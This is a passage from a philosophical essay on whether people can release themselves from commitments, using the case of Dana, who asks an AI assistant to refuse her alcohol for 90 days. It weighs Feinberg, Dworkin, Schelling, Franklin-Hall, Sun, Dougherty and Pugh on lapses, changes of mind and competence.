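Schaab prefers to divide people by the roles they occupy at the same time. He starts from Schofield's case, in which someone who would rather play video games than finish a paper owes it to his later self to finish it. Schaab then supposes that the later self can release him, through time travel or telepathy. This doesn't seem to make the duty any less binding, since other people can release us from our promises too. Finally, Schaab supposes that the person holds both viewpoints now, one as a philosopher and the other as a gamer.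 The duty still binds him, and he can waive it only as a philosopher. Wanting to play isn't enough, because he doesn't have that desire as a philosopher.

This view gives sensible results in Dana's case. Suppose she made her promise as a mother who wanted clear-headed mornings. Discovering that drink had never caused her bad mornings could release her, but wanting a glass of wine could not. Schaab has a similar example of a man who promises himself to save up for a laptop and then gets a pay rise. But Kanygina doubts that people are divided in this way, since they usually weigh their aims against one another and rank them. She also thinks that Schaab still has to explain what makes a demand from one role legitimate. Dana's change of mind might even consist in caring less about the role in which she made the promise, and then it is unclear from which viewpoint she could release herself.

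### A "never mind" that fails

Kanygina argues, without dividing the person into parts, that people can release themselves from promises to themselves, but not simply by opting out. In her view, releasing someone is like consent in that it makes permissible what would otherwise be wrong, and a drunk or confused person can't do it validly. People can also release others when doing so doesn't serve their own interests, so she concludes that the power must come from their will rather than their welfare. Specifically, it comes from their ability to reflect on their desires and endorse or reject them. A release that bypasses this ability therefore has no effect.

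She illustrates this with two people who inject themselves with the same risky experimental drug. Bob, a medical student, does it in a fit of bravado to impress senior colleagues, although he knows they can't approve of anything so reckless. Saloni, the project's leading scientist, does it because she is one test away from a breakthrough and thinks the risk is worth taking. If people owe it to themselves not to cause themselves gratuitous harm, Saloni releases herself from that duty and Bob violates it.

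By this standard, Dana's sober lapse doesn't release her, because on reflection she still endorses the 90 days. Kanygina says much the same of Linda, a diabetic who tells herself that a piece or two of cake can't hurt. Linda is responsible for what she does, and her later guilt is appropriate, but she has not released herself.

But the same standard seems too high for releases between people. If Dana tells her brother to forget a debt, knowing that she can't afford to and will regret it, he no longer owes her the money. Kanygina notices a similar problem in a footnote, that her view seems to imply that a weak-willed adulterer doesn't consent to sex. She replies that consent may come in degrees, and that the parallel between consenting to others and to oneself has limits. But she uses that parallel to show that a release can fail, so its limits weaken her case for a stricter standard.

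*Wronging Oneself*, by Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt, offers a lower standard. It holds that people have the same basic rights against themselves as against others, and that a decision waives such a right only if it is competent, voluntary and informed. The same lapse would probably meet this standard, as it meets Feinberg's, and her decision to drink would then release her after all. This position seems more consistent, but it means that she is released by the deliberate lapses she presumably made the promise to prevent.

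Being drunk is a harder case. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt argue that drink matters less when people act on themselves than when they act on others, because nobody is pressing them, they know what they want, and they can stop as soon as they want to. They compare this to a happily drunk couple on honeymoon, who come to no harm. The argument doesn't carry over easily to Dana ordering more drink at her friend's flat, because it relies on the absence of harm and painful regret, and both are likely in her case.

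Tim Oakley considers how strong the duty is. According to Kanygina, he holds that people have a moral right to direct their own lives, so they can change what they ought, on balance, to do by deciding on a course of action. Such a right would presumably outweigh a trivial duty more easily than a grave one. Dana's wish for an hour of videos could then cancel the video limit, while the same sort of wish might not cancel the promise about alcohol.

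### When somebody else holds the promise

Bringing in another person doesn't always stop Dana from releasing herself. It depends on who promised what to whom:

| Arrangement | Who can end it |
|---|---|
| Dana promises her sister not to drink. | Her sister |
| A friend promises Dana to refuse her alcohol. | Dana |
| A friend promises Dana to refuse her, and Dana gives her sister the say over release. | Her sister |
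| A friend promises Dana to refuse her, and Dana promises him not to let him off. | Dana and the friend together |

The last two arrangements adapt cases that Muñoz reports from Daniel Kading, an early critic of Singer. In the final row, Dana receives the friend's promise but has promised the friend not to waive it. Since the friend can release her from that second promise, the guard holds only as long as at least one of them wants it to. Dana may also be able to take back the power she gave her sister, because people can usually revoke their consent to restraint.

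There may also be looser arrangements. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, argues that people can take on an obligation to someone else while keeping the power to release themselves. Dana might tell a running partner that she won't drink until the race and will let him know if she changes her mind. She then has an obligation to him, which she can end by telling him. Releasing herself and having a drink are therefore separate events, just as getting Carol's agreement is separate from riding her bicycle.

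But it matters how readily the other person lets Dana off. Muñoz imagines promising someone a lift from the airport, knowing that they will gladly find another way home if he asks. He thinks the promise gives him a reason not to abandon them without asking, but no reason to drive to the airport. Schaab disagrees, because the promise lapses only if Muñoz asks first, and until then it seems like an ordinary promise. Even on Muñoz's view, a promise to someone who always agrees to release her makes some difference, since Dana has to ask.

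An app isn't a second party in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes two main accounts of what it is to owe something to someone. On one, the duty is linked to what is good for that person. On the other, the person has the standing to demand that the duty be met or the power to waive it. A blocking app has no interests, and it can't hold a grievance or forgive one. If Dana promises the app to watch less, the app is like the petunias in another of Muñoz's examples. Someone who promises a neighbour to water the petunias and then forgets has wronged the neighbour, not the plants.

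An AI assistant can produce the sentence "I release you", but that would change what Dana owes only if she owed the assistant her sobriety. Even if an assistant had interests, which is disputed, her glass of wine would hardly set them back. The company behind the assistant could more plausibly be a party to a promise, but Dana hasn't promised it anything about her drinking. The company has undertaken to refuse her, as the friend did, and she can normally release it from that undertaking unless she clearly gave up that power on day 1.

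### What a check would find out

If self-release can fail, the assistant needs to check whether an instruction from day 40 has replaced a conflicting one from day 1. The question it should ask depends on the standard for a valid release. On Kanygina's standard, it should ask whether Dana still wants the 90 days, because a release against her own considered view is void. On Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt's, it should check for drunkenness, pressure or ignorance, and accept a sober "I know, and I want it anyway" as a release.

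Kanygina also explains why a holder might ask for more evidence when more is at stake. Whether a surgeon has a patient's consent is a separate question from whether she is justified in believing she has it. In an example Kanygina takes from Alexander Guerrero, someone who has knocked at an abandoned house, looked inside, asked the neighbours and come back a week later knows enough to leave the house out of a population count, but not enough to demolish it. Similarly, a quick "yes, I'm sure" may be enough evidence for the videos but not for the alcohol. Unlike Feinberg's sliding threshold, this approach keeps the standard for the choice itself the same and requires only better evidence that Dana meets it.

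The comparison with surgery has limits, though. A surgeon who is mistaken about consent wrongs the patient, but an assistant that wrongly believes Dana has released herself has at most helped her break a promise to herself. Kanygina also assumes that the surgeon is allowed to do nothing. An assistant that declines to order wine may be in that position, but an app that keeps blocking Dana's phone is not simply doing nothing, because the block continues until the app lifts it.

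Even if Dana's attempt to release herself fails, the holder is not automatically entitled to keep refusing. A stranger may not take money from Dana's purse to repay what she owes her brother, and it is no clearer that a stranger may enforce what she owes herself. Schofield defends some paternalism on the basis of duties to oneself, but Muñoz leaves open whether it makes sense to enforce them at all. A holder has a better claim than a stranger because Dana appointed it, so its authority depends on what she asked it to do.

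If Singer is right, or if any decision to drink cancels the promise, a check can't reveal anything about the promise, and the holder needs another reason to check. It could rely, as soft paternalists do, on a real doubt about whether a dangerous choice is voluntary. Or it could point out that Dana asked on day 1 to be questioned before any release, so checking would carry out her instruction, at least until she told it to stop asking.

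## When an earlier and a later wish conflict, which one counts?

Suppose Dana tells the assistant to stop asking and order the wine. It now has two conflicting instructions from the same person. Krzysztof Pelc (*Ulysses Unbound*, 2026) poses this problem to his graduate students by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

Two of Dana's requests, both made when she is sober and rested, help to compare the answers. In the lapse, she still wants to finish the 90 days. In the change of mind, she decides after a week's thought to drink in moderation.

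### Feinberg's comparison

When a person's earlier and later requests conflict, Feinberg asks which is closer to being genuinely voluntary, or better reflects the person's settled disposition (*Harm to Self*, "Personal Sovereignty and Its Boundaries," p. 82). In one example, a man asks a friend to wake him at five in the morning and ignore his protests. At five he mumbles that he has changed his mind, and the friend may go by what he said when he was clear-headed. In another, a man with a drinking problem asks his host, a week before a party, to refuse him a third drink whatever he says then. If he gets excited at the party and demands one, the host should stick to the earlier request. Feinberg also thinks Odysseus's sailors are right to leave him tied up, because the Sirens have enchanted him and his plea to be released is no more voluntary than a choice made under coercion or fraud.

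The later request can also be the more voluntary one. A man who is enraged, or briefly depressed after a shock, might make a friend promise to do something and to treat the request as irrevocable. If he recovers, thinks it over and asks to take it back, the friend may let him. Dana could be in this position, since people often swear off drink when hungover, and Feinberg counts both pain and a powerful mood as distorting circumstances. If she set up the 90 days at seven in the morning, sick and ashamed, and asks for release on a quiet Sunday afternoon, her request to drink is more voluntary than her earlier one.

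Feinberg says the comparison is easy only when one choice is *substantially* less than voluntary. This restriction matters because smaller differences are very common. *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* notes that competence comes in degrees, so a patient may meet the usual standard both when signing an agreement and when later refusing treatment, but be less competent the second time. If any such difference were enough to discount the later wish, a holder could refuse to release anyone who was a little more tired than on the day they signed up.

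In the two-drink example, the host has two reasons to refuse, because the guest is in no state to decide and had earlier told the host to ignore him. If the guest instead had his two drinks over a long dinner and then calmly asked for a third, the host's only reason to refuse would be the earlier instruction.

### Two equally voluntary choices

Feinberg calls this the hardest case. He argues (p. 83) that the earlier choice governs if the person fully voluntarily gave up the right to revoke it, or explicitly told somebody else not to accept contrary instructions. This is because the "earlier self" and the "later self" are one person at different times, and a sovereign person may decide about his own future. If people could never trade future freedom for something they want now, they might have more freedom over a lifetime, but they would have less say over how to use it.

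Feinberg considers the reply that the later self may be a different person. Donald Regan argued that a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet, gets hurt and becomes prudent is a different person in the relevant respect, so others may protect her from her reckless earlier self. Feinberg answers that she keeps her name, her debts and her police record, and that it would be more honest to call the protection paternalism. Even a murderer who reforms on death row must be the same man, he argues, or he would have nothing to repent. Dana's move from abstinence to moderation is a much smaller change than either, so she can't complain on day 40 that a stranger made the commitment.

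Feinberg finds Parfit's Russian nobleman the most persuasive example for the other side. The young man will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he expects his socialist ideals to fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. Feinberg calls him "Boris", a name he borrows from Regan, and supposes that Boris does turn conservative and begs her to consent.

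Feinberg thinks that her duty is plain, for these reasons:

- The young Boris acted freely and knew what might follow.
- He gave up his right to release her from the promise, so his change of mind can't cancel it.
- Even if the young Boris no longer existed, the promise would stand, just as wills and insurance policies outlast the people who make them.
- Boris's change of mind is exactly what the promise was meant to guard against, so it can't be a reason for dropping the promise.

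However, Feinberg allows (p. 87) that she might rightly relent out of pity or simple humanity, for instance if refusing would make Boris permanently and severely miserable. She would then be breaking a real obligation for a weightier reason, and she should admit it. Telling herself that the old Boris no longer exists would be evading responsibility.

The example is less helpful for judging Dana's case for two reasons. First, the peasants stand to gain the land, so some of the sympathy for the wife's firmness may be sympathy for them, whereas nobody stands to gain land if Dana stays sober. Second, Boris foresaw a change in his values, while Dana probably foresaw cravings.

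If she said on day 1, "Refuse even if I beg, and even if I tell you I've changed my mind," then under Feinberg's rule the holder should keep refusing both in the lapse and after the change of mind. If she said only "Refuse even if I beg," her instruction covers the lapse, but a decision she reached over a week probably does not count as begging. The holder could still relent, as Boris's wife could, but 50 days without an assistant to order wine is much less serious than permanent misery.

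Feinberg's rule also doesn't depend on how much harm is at stake. If Dana had said "no matter what I say" about the videos, that instruction would bind the holder as firmly as the one about alcohol. Many people would find it absurd for software to keep videos from a calm adult who wants them back. If they are right, the instruction alone can't justify refusing her the alcohol either.

### Precedent autonomy

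The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who defined paternalism) reaches a different answer. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he asks whether doctors must follow the wishes that people with dementia expressed when they were competent. He calls the authority of a person's earlier wishes over what happens to them later "precedent autonomy".

Dworkin starts by asking why anyone should respect a choice that is bad for the person making it. He thinks autonomy matters because it makes people responsible for shaping their lives by their own convictions and character, and that it protects the capacity to do this even in people who largely waste it. He rejects the popular explanation that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let people smoke when they themselves agree that smoking is bad for them.

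Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later weakens and asks for one. The case has three versions:

- He needs a transfusion to live, and pleads for it while competent. Dworkin would give it to him.
- He pleads while competent, and everyone is sure that he will be appalled tomorrow. Dworkin would still give it to him.
- The accident that made the transfusion necessary has also temporarily deranged him, and he demands it in that state. Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy, because he never changed his mind while he was in charge of his life.

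The man's likely regret does not decide which wish counts. He will regret the transfusion in both the second and third versions, but only in the second did he make a new decision that could replace the old one.

By this reasoning, the holder should release Dana whether she is having a lapse or has changed her mind, even if she gave up the right to revoke on day 1 and will regret her choice tomorrow. Dworkin says in a note that at least some weak-willed choices are exercises of autonomy, and that it would be a serious mistake to confuse them with lost capacity. The day-1 instruction would govern only if Dana had lost the capacity for autonomy at 23:40, and a glass or two of wine would hardly make her deranged.

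The Witness example is strong evidence that a competent plea can defeat an earlier instruction, but the plea is for life, and refusing it would be irreversible. Doctors might give the transfusion out of humanity, as Boris's wife could relent out of humanity, without thinking that the earlier instruction had lost its authority. An example about wine would test Dworkin's view more fairly, and intuitions about it are much less firm.

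Dworkin also requires an actual past decision that covered the person's present situation. It isn't enough for others to infer what would suit the person's character. So an assistant that had only noticed Dana's interest in fitness couldn't cite precedent autonomy as a reason for withholding wine.

### Dresser and Jaworska on the present person

Dworkin later applied his view to Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed extremely happy, by supposing that she had once signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment. Dresser (1995) replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, credits Dresser with the point that people may also be too pessimistic about dementia when they sign. Franklin-Hall quotes an earlier article in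 which Dresser calls it nonsense to say that privacy and dignity affect the well-being of many patients who are no longer mentally able to care about them.

Agnieszka Jaworska objects, in an argument Franklin-Hall also sets out, that Dworkin asks too much of the present person. Dworkin goes back to people's earlier values once they no longer have a view of their life as a whole. Jaworska thinks that many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's still value things, meaning they can say something about why a thing is good and see that they might be mistaken. In her view, others should treat them like anyone else whose values change. In later work she requires only that a person can still care about something in a sustained way.

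Dresser and Jaworska write mainly about what is good for patients who can no longer decide for themselves, so their arguments apply to Dana only by extension. If the present outlook of someone with dementia can outweigh an old directive, the considered view of a competent adult presumably can too. That supports releasing Dana after her change of mind.

Respecting the present Dana doesn't settle the lapse, because at 23:40 she both values sobriety and desires a drink. On Jaworska's account, people think it would be a mistake to lose their values, but they don't think this about every desire. The holder still has to decide whether to go by what Dana values or by what she is asking for.

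Dana's situation also differs from dementia. Nobody can restore Margo's abilities and ask her about the directive, but if Dana is drunk or exhausted, the holder can usually wait until tomorrow and ask her again.

### Schelling's rival selves

Feinberg is confident that the earlier Odysseus is the real one. The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, doubts that there is always a real one. He is interested in people who act "as if" two selves took turns in command, each wanting to frustrate the other. Someone who normally makes sure his hotel room has a television might, on another trip, pay extra for a room without one, because he knows he will want to watch the late movie. Ordinary changes of mood don't count, because someone who plans dinner after breakfast is happy to let her evening appetite decide.

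Schelling's main example comes from a film of *Moby Dick*. After the whale has severed Ahab's leg, three seamen hold him down while the blacksmith approaches with a red-hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab knows what will happen if they leave the wound alone, but begs them to stop anyway. They ignore him, and later he shows no sign of resenting it. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, because he would thank the men himself. Then he noticed that he was saying so while nobody was about to burn him. He admits to a similar bias about people who won't get out of bed, since he writes only when he is awake.

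He concludes that he cannot weigh an hour of agony against the rest of a life, even when both are his own, just as he cannot weigh one person's pain against another's life. So when he favors the Ahab who wants to live, he is taking a side without being able to make that comparison.

Schelling's later example is a patient who pleads every night to die and is relieved every midday that nobody listened. The night-time self may be in agony that the daytime self soon forgets, or may be suffering from a gloom that ends at dawn. "Both selves can be authentic," he says, and then the question is how to deal fairly with two selves that want opposite things.

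In Dana's lapse, then, there may be no fact about which Dana is the real one. Schelling observes that bystanders usually side with the sober self who asked for help, partly because they will have to explain themselves to that self in the morning. He also admits that bystanders have interests of their own, such as wanting other people to behave well. A company that earns money from Dana's sobriety, or from her wine, also has an interest in what she does.

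In a footnote, Schelling reports Jon Elster's suggestion that the authentic self can be identified because typically only one self plans ahead and makes arrangements to constrain the other. This would favour Dana's day 1 wish in the lapse, when she later thinks only about tonight. It doesn't favour her day 1 wish in the change of mind, because she is also planning when she works out how to drink in moderation.

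Schelling treats a change of mind as a separate difficulty. He imagines arranging to pay a penalty whenever someone catches him smoking, then learning that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke, or that tobacco can't harm him. He asks how anyone could design an exception for such cases that people couldn't use just to escape the commitment.

One of his own proposals includes a kind of release check. People might sign a contract requiring another party to keep them in a cell until they have gone 30 days without smoking, and they could not release that party from it. If someone screamed to get out, an inspector would find out why. If the person only wanted cigarettes, the authorities could certify that the contract was being enforced and ignore any further screams. Under this check, an emergency or a new fact could justify release, but a wish to smoke could not, even if it was voluntary.

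Schelling only suggests the idea, and he has serious doubts about it. He worries that the wrong self may sign first, and that employers, judges or spouses may pressure people into "voluntary" restrictions. American law at the time would not have let a weight-loss camp hold a guest who asked to leave, whatever he had signed. Schelling writes, "When Mr. Hyde says 'let me out' they have to let him out." The Army may hold a recruit who changes his mind, but it has its own interest in the contract, and the person holding Dana's resolution normally has no such interest.

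### Franklin-Hall's condition

In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) offers a rule for telling a lapse from a change of mind. Suppose A makes a Ulysses contract with B at *t*₁, and asks B at *t*₂ to let her out of it. Franklin-Hall argues that A had the authority to make the contract only insofar as the wish she expressed at *t*₁ is truer to the values still attributable to her at *t*₂ than the wish she expresses then.

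This works well for the lapse. On day 40 Dana still values finishing the 90 days, and her instruction from day 1 expresses that value better than her request for wine does. If she made a Ulysses contract, it meets the condition. If she has changed her mind, the contract no longer meets it, even if she said on day 1 that no change of mind should count. By the same reasoning, the young Boris had no authority to bind the older Boris, who has given up socialism.

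When an earlier and a later wish conflict, it matters whether the value behind the earlier one is still attributable to the person. Franklin-Hall (2024), writing about dementia, explains this through what he calls answerability. People are answerable for giving up a value if they can still understand why they held it, so that it makes sense to ask them why they changed their mind. This is true even if they drifted away from the value without deciding to. His example is Don, who always meant to stay a bachelor and now loves family life. Don finds his old outlook alien but can see what appealed to him about it, so his new values replace the old ones. By contrast, Alzheimer's disease has left Mr O'Connor, a religious man in one of Jaworska's examples, unable to understand his faith. Franklin-Hall thinks O'Connor never revised his religious values, so they still bear on what is good for him.

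Dana is like Don. After forty days without a drink, she still understands why she wanted to quit. If she gradually stopped caring about the 90 days without ever sitting down to think it over, she would still be answerable for the change.

Franklin-Hall's condition is hardest to apply when a request falls between a lapse and a change of mind. At 23:40 Dana may sincerely believe that the 90 days were a silly idea, and believe the opposite at breakfast. Franklin-Hall describes values as what a person holds on reflection and in a calm and collected state, and people keep them while asleep. A judgement that lasts an hour probably doesn't revise such a value. But during that hour Dana may be unable to tell whether her values have changed, and she would say the same thing to the assistant either way. Odysseus's sailors were better placed to judge his request, because Circe had warned him about the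 Sirens before he sailed.

Franklin-Hall's condition is the best of these accounts of what a Ulysses contract can do, because it explains why ignoring Dana's plea might be loyal to her when she lapses but not when she changes her mind. But the holder has to know what Dana values on day 40, and can't learn that from her instruction on day 1.

### Commitments that leave the right to revoke

The verdicts differ most if Dana expressly gave up the right to revoke on day 1. This table assumes that she did, and that she is sober and rested on both days:

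| | Lapse | Change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Feinberg | Keep refusing | Keep refusing, if her instruction covered a change of mind |
| Ronald Dworkin | Release her | Release her |
| Dresser and Jaworska, by extension | No clear answer | Release her |
| Schelling | Take a side, since neither self is clearly the real one | Provide a way out, if the holder can tell that the change is real |
| Franklin-Hall | The contract can bind her | Release her |

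Most commitments, including a plain "refuse for 90 days", contain no such waiver. Feinberg notes that people may understand an arrangement from the start as tentative and revocable, and his rule favours the earlier choice only when the person has fully voluntarily given up the right to revoke it. A box Dana ticked without reading wouldn't meet that standard. Franklin-Hall's condition doesn't help the holder either, because it limits what a Ulysses contract can do and doesn't turn an ordinary commitment into one.

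There are good reasons not to assume that Dana waived her right to revoke. Bagchi (2018), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, argues that the same ideal of agency makes both promises and the ability to revise them valuable, because people keep reconsidering their aims. Courts usually enforce contracts that people regret, but Matsumura (2014), in *Binding Future Selves*, finds them more hesitant about matters of great personal significance. Whether to drink is such a matter for Dana. If she wants her later requests ignored, she can say so in a sentence, as some psychiatric patients do in writing, so she loses little if the holder assumes that she kept the right to revoke.

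With an ordinary commitment, then, the holder should release Dana after her change of mind, and also in the lapse if her choice is voluntary enough. Even though she says in the lapse that she still wants the goal, she kept the power to end the arrangement, and soft paternalism does not take that power away from a person who uses it badly with a clear head.

The holder may still need to find out whether Dana means to end the commitment. "Order me some wine" is not the same as "end the 90 days". She may have forgotten that the commitment is still running, or she may want one evening off and the refusals back tomorrow. The assistant can ask what she means without deciding whether her earlier or later wish counts, because it is trying to understand her latest instruction. Lifting the video limit for tonight is also different from deleting it, but there the assistant could just lift it for tonight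 and leave it in place for tomorrow.

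## Should leaving a commitment require a clearer mind than making it?

Suppose that Dana was tired and upset when she set up her 90 days, and that she is just as tired and upset at 23:40 on day 40. The assistant took her word the first time. Whether it may doubt her word now depends on how clear a mind each decision requires, and there are three positions:

- Leaving requires a clearer mind. The assistant can accept the vow at once and still question the request to end it.
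- Both require the same. If Dana was fit to start the 90 days, she is fit to end them in the same state. If she is too drunk to end them, she is also too drunk to extend them to a year.
- Leaving requires less. Dana needs a clear head to give someone power over her, but she can take it back in almost any state.

Each position seems right in some cases. When a party guest hands over his car keys and later demands them back, most people would want the host to be slower to return them than she was to take them. But hardly anyone thinks a dental patient must prove he is calm before the dentist has to stop drilling.

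### Jessica and the canyon swing

Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, argues for the lower standard using a video that went viral in 2013. A woman named Jessica stands at the edge of a canyon, about to make a 100-metre bungee jump. Her boyfriend, Clayton, keeps counting down, but she can't jump. She repeatedly tells him not to push her, and he assures her that he won't. Then he pushes her and laughs. Viewers called him a monster, but Jessica explained in an interview that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he had.

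Sun argues that Clayton wronged Jessica all the same:

1. Consent makes it permissible to do to someone what would otherwise be wrong, and pushing someone off a cliff without consent is seriously wrong.
2. Failing to push someone who did consent is not a comparable wrong.
3. So anyone who is unsure whether the consent still holds takes a much bigger moral risk by acting than by holding back.
4. The standard for giving consent should therefore be high, and the standard for revoking it low. Pain, fear and anxiety can invalidate a yes, but they are legitimate reasons for a no.

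Sun compares this with sex. Suppose someone agrees to it knowing she will be afraid, and then becomes too afraid to go on. If her partner continues, he rapes her, and the more frantic she is, the worse the wrong seems. The comparison is convincing for Jessica but less so for surgery. Sex is worth having only with someone who wants it at the time, but an operation can save a patient who hates it throughout.

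Jessica's gratitude doesn't excuse Clayton either. Sun imagines a surgeon who repairs a broken nose and adds cosmetic work that the patient has refused, correctly predicting that the patient will love the result. The surgeon has still wronged the patient. Likewise, a holder can't justify ignoring Dana merely by predicting that she will be grateful tomorrow.

Sun argues that nobody has the authority to take away their future self's power to protect their body by saying no. One objection is that the frightened Jessica isn't herself, so respecting her autonomy means following the calm Jessica who asked for the push. Sun replies that consent protects bodily integrity as well as autonomy. Autonomy gives priority to what people endorse when calm, but bodily integrity concerns how they experience their own body at a particular moment, and a terrified person still has that experience even if she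 can no longer reason well.

Sun's main evidence is how people feel when they override such a plea. A woman tells her family that if she ever becomes suicidal, they should get her into hospital, even against her will. When it happens, she begs them not to, and becomes so desperate that the doctors lock her in a room alone. Sun thinks the family and doctors are right to do this, but will feel something like guilt because they have acted without her consent. That feeling suggests they have wronged her, but people also feel guilty when they have wronged nobody, for example after surviving an accident that killed a friend.

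Sun's argument covers only high-stakes consent to what others do to one's body, so it doesn't apply to property or to brushing past someone on a crowded bus. It also allows others to sometimes stop a suicide attempt or treat a young child by force, though the lack of consent still counts against doing so. It would probably allow the force used on Schelling's Ahab, whose shipmates held him down for the hot iron. Sun suggests in a note that people may be allowed to hold *themselves* to earlier commitments, even if others may not hold them to earlier consent. That exempts Dana's own resolve, but not necessarily a friend who enforces it.

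### Calm and disturbed refusals

Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, agrees that people can normally take back their consent, but only if their refusal is "well-formed", meaning that they refuse in a suitable state of mind. For example, if Alfred asks a friend to pierce his ear and then loses his nerve, the friend must leave the ear alone, even knowing that Alfred always regrets backing out. But if the Sirens' song had driven Odysseus insane, his refusal to be tied up would not cancel his earlier consent. Dougherty thinks the same is plausible for a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then, in pain and fear, asks the surgeon to stop. Sun disagrees and thinks a surgeon who carries on violates the patient.

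Something could change a person's wishes without disturbing their mind. The philosopher Andy Egan invented "Subtle Sirens", whose song leaves Odysseus calm and rational but makes him temporarily prefer listening to them over going home to his wife and son. Dougherty thinks that if the sailors keep him tied up, they are in effect kidnapping him. A conference audience disagreed, 27 to 10. We can't tell why from the vote. Some may have been thinking of the strange cause of his new preference, and others of his waiting family. Dougherty responds by leaving open exactly what counts as well-formed.

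Dougherty defends giving present refusals priority over earlier consent because doing so is useful. People make mistakes when they give consent, and they couldn't correct them if a first yes were final. For example, Antonio, deeply in love, tells his boyfriend that he may enter his home whenever he likes, and later the two become bitter enemies. It is also easier to find out what someone wants now than what they meant last week, because one can ask. People who want to bind themselves can do so in other ways. Alfred, for example, could promise not to back out, or promise to mow his enemy's lawn for a year if he does.

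The exception for disturbed refusals weakens this defence. In another of Dougherty's examples, Maria has several drinks in a bar, invites Daniel home for sex, and changes her mind on the way. Dougherty argues that her present "no" leaves no room for a reasonable mistake. But if drunkenness could make a refusal ill-formed, Daniel could claim that she was in no state to refuse. Dougherty notes that Daniel would have other moral reasons to stop, but it is better not to give him the excuse. Sun's simpler rule is safer for sex, and wherever the person judging the refusal stands to gain. The exception is easier to accept for a surgeon who gains nothing by carrying on and may be saving a life.

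Both of Dana's sober requests, the lapse and the change of mind, would probably count as well-formed, so Dougherty would let either one end a permission she had given. The permission would remain in force only if she made the request when very drunk or frantic.

### Accepting a treatment and refusing it

The case for a higher standard comes from Feinberg's rule that riskier choices must be more voluntary, which would make a commitment harder to leave when leaving could lead to serious harm. But the rule depends on the risk of the choice, whether someone is making a commitment or leaving it. Lifting the video limit is as safe as setting it. Making a commitment can also be the more dangerous choice, since someone who is physically dependent on alcohol can become gravely ill by quitting all at once.

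Medical ethicists have long argued about a similar asymmetry. Buchanan and Brock's *Deciding for Others* (1986) held that the standard of competence should vary with the expected harms and benefits of the choice, so a patient might be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. An English judgment, *Re T* (1992), took a similar view: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

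The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected in 1991 that people who favour paternalism could set the standard for competence unattainably high whenever they thought the risk was great, and so low for patients who agree with their doctors that even badly confused ones would meet it. He added that "never override a competent patient" becomes an empty rule if doctors may raise the standard whenever they dislike the outcome. Pope makes much the same complaint about stretching soft paternalism.

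Brock answered that the rule would be empty only if wanting to override the patient were enough to find her incompetent, and he thought that other criteria had to be met too. He also argued that accepting and refusing involve different reasoning processes, since they lead to different choices. That second reply isn't convincing, because a patient deciding about an operation needs to understand what will happen with and without it, whichever she chooses.

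Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that took a side on this question. Of these, 22 supported a threshold that rises with risk, 12 supported a fixed threshold but stronger evidence when more is at stake, and 7 supported neither. Part of the disagreement is about what "capacity" means. Some writers use it for a set of mental abilities, and others for the authority to decide, which can more naturally depend on the consequences.

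Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, argue that anyone competent to accept a treatment is also competent to refuse it. Their example is a severely depressed man who refuses food, fluids and electroconvulsive therapy because he wants to die. He understands his illness and what the doctors propose. One day he feels slightly less hopeless and agrees to treatment, but he refuses again just as the doctors are about to insert the drip. His understanding stays the same throughout. Culver and Gert think the doctors may treat him against his will, but should admit that they are doing so because his decision is seriously irrational, not because he is incompetent.

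This is hard paternalism, limited to refusals that benefit no one and lead to death or to serious and permanent injury. A competent patient's mildly irrational refusal must be respected, and presumably so must most people's wish for a glass of wine.

### One threshold, with better evidence when more is at stake

Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, tries to keep a single threshold for capacity while explaining why doctors examine dangerous refusals more closely. Pugh's example is Joe, who needs a safe operation that could save his life. Pugh argues that Joe needs the same abilities to refuse it as to accept it, but his doctors need better evidence of those abilities if he refuses. This resembles Kanygina's point that a quick "yes, I'm sure" may be enough evidence for a small matter but not for a large one.

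The philosopher Ian Wilks offers a rival argument, comparing Joe with a moderately skilled acrobat. The acrobat may be competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one, so perhaps the same mental abilities can be sufficient for a safe choice but not for a dangerous one. Pugh replies that walking a tightrope competently includes not getting hurt, whereas people can autonomously decide to do something that hurts them.

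Another proposal, from Thomas Douglas, is to demand more of people who refuse than of people who agree, because wrongly accepting a confused refusal does more harm than wrongly accepting a confused agreement. Pugh objects that this ignores the opposite mistake of forcing treatment on a competent person who doesn't want it. A stricter standard makes one mistake rarer and the other more common, but better evidence can reduce both. Suppose Elliot has agreed to live in a care home, breaks his leg, and tells hospital staff that he won't go back. The nurses think he is depressed and confused. A specialist might find that he isn't depressed, while his daughter might report that his refusal contradicts everything he has told her for months.

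Wilks had already objected that checking people less carefully in effect holds them to a lower standard, as when a teacher sets an easier exam. Pugh answers that an easy exam may let ignorant students pass, but it doesn't make them less ignorant. So, on Pugh's view, once the assistant knows exactly how tired Dana is, the danger of drink can't by itself make that degree of tiredness disqualifying.

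Pugh also considers how checking burdens the person. It takes time, knowing that others doubt your mind can be distressing, and repeated doubts may weaken people's trust in their own judgement. Those burdens are justified when Joe refuses, but not when he accepts. By the same reasoning, Dana's assistant may question a request to end the 90 days without also questioning her every evening that she wants to continue.

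Govert den Hartogh, another philosopher whom Berens and Kim quote, adds a condition that keeps this fair. A patient's refusal may prompt the investigation, but if he is found to lack competence, his agreement doesn't count either. If the assistant decides at 23:40 that Dana is too drunk to end her commitment, it should also turn her down if she asks it ten minutes later, full of remorse, to refuse her alcohol for five years.

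### Checking the vow as well

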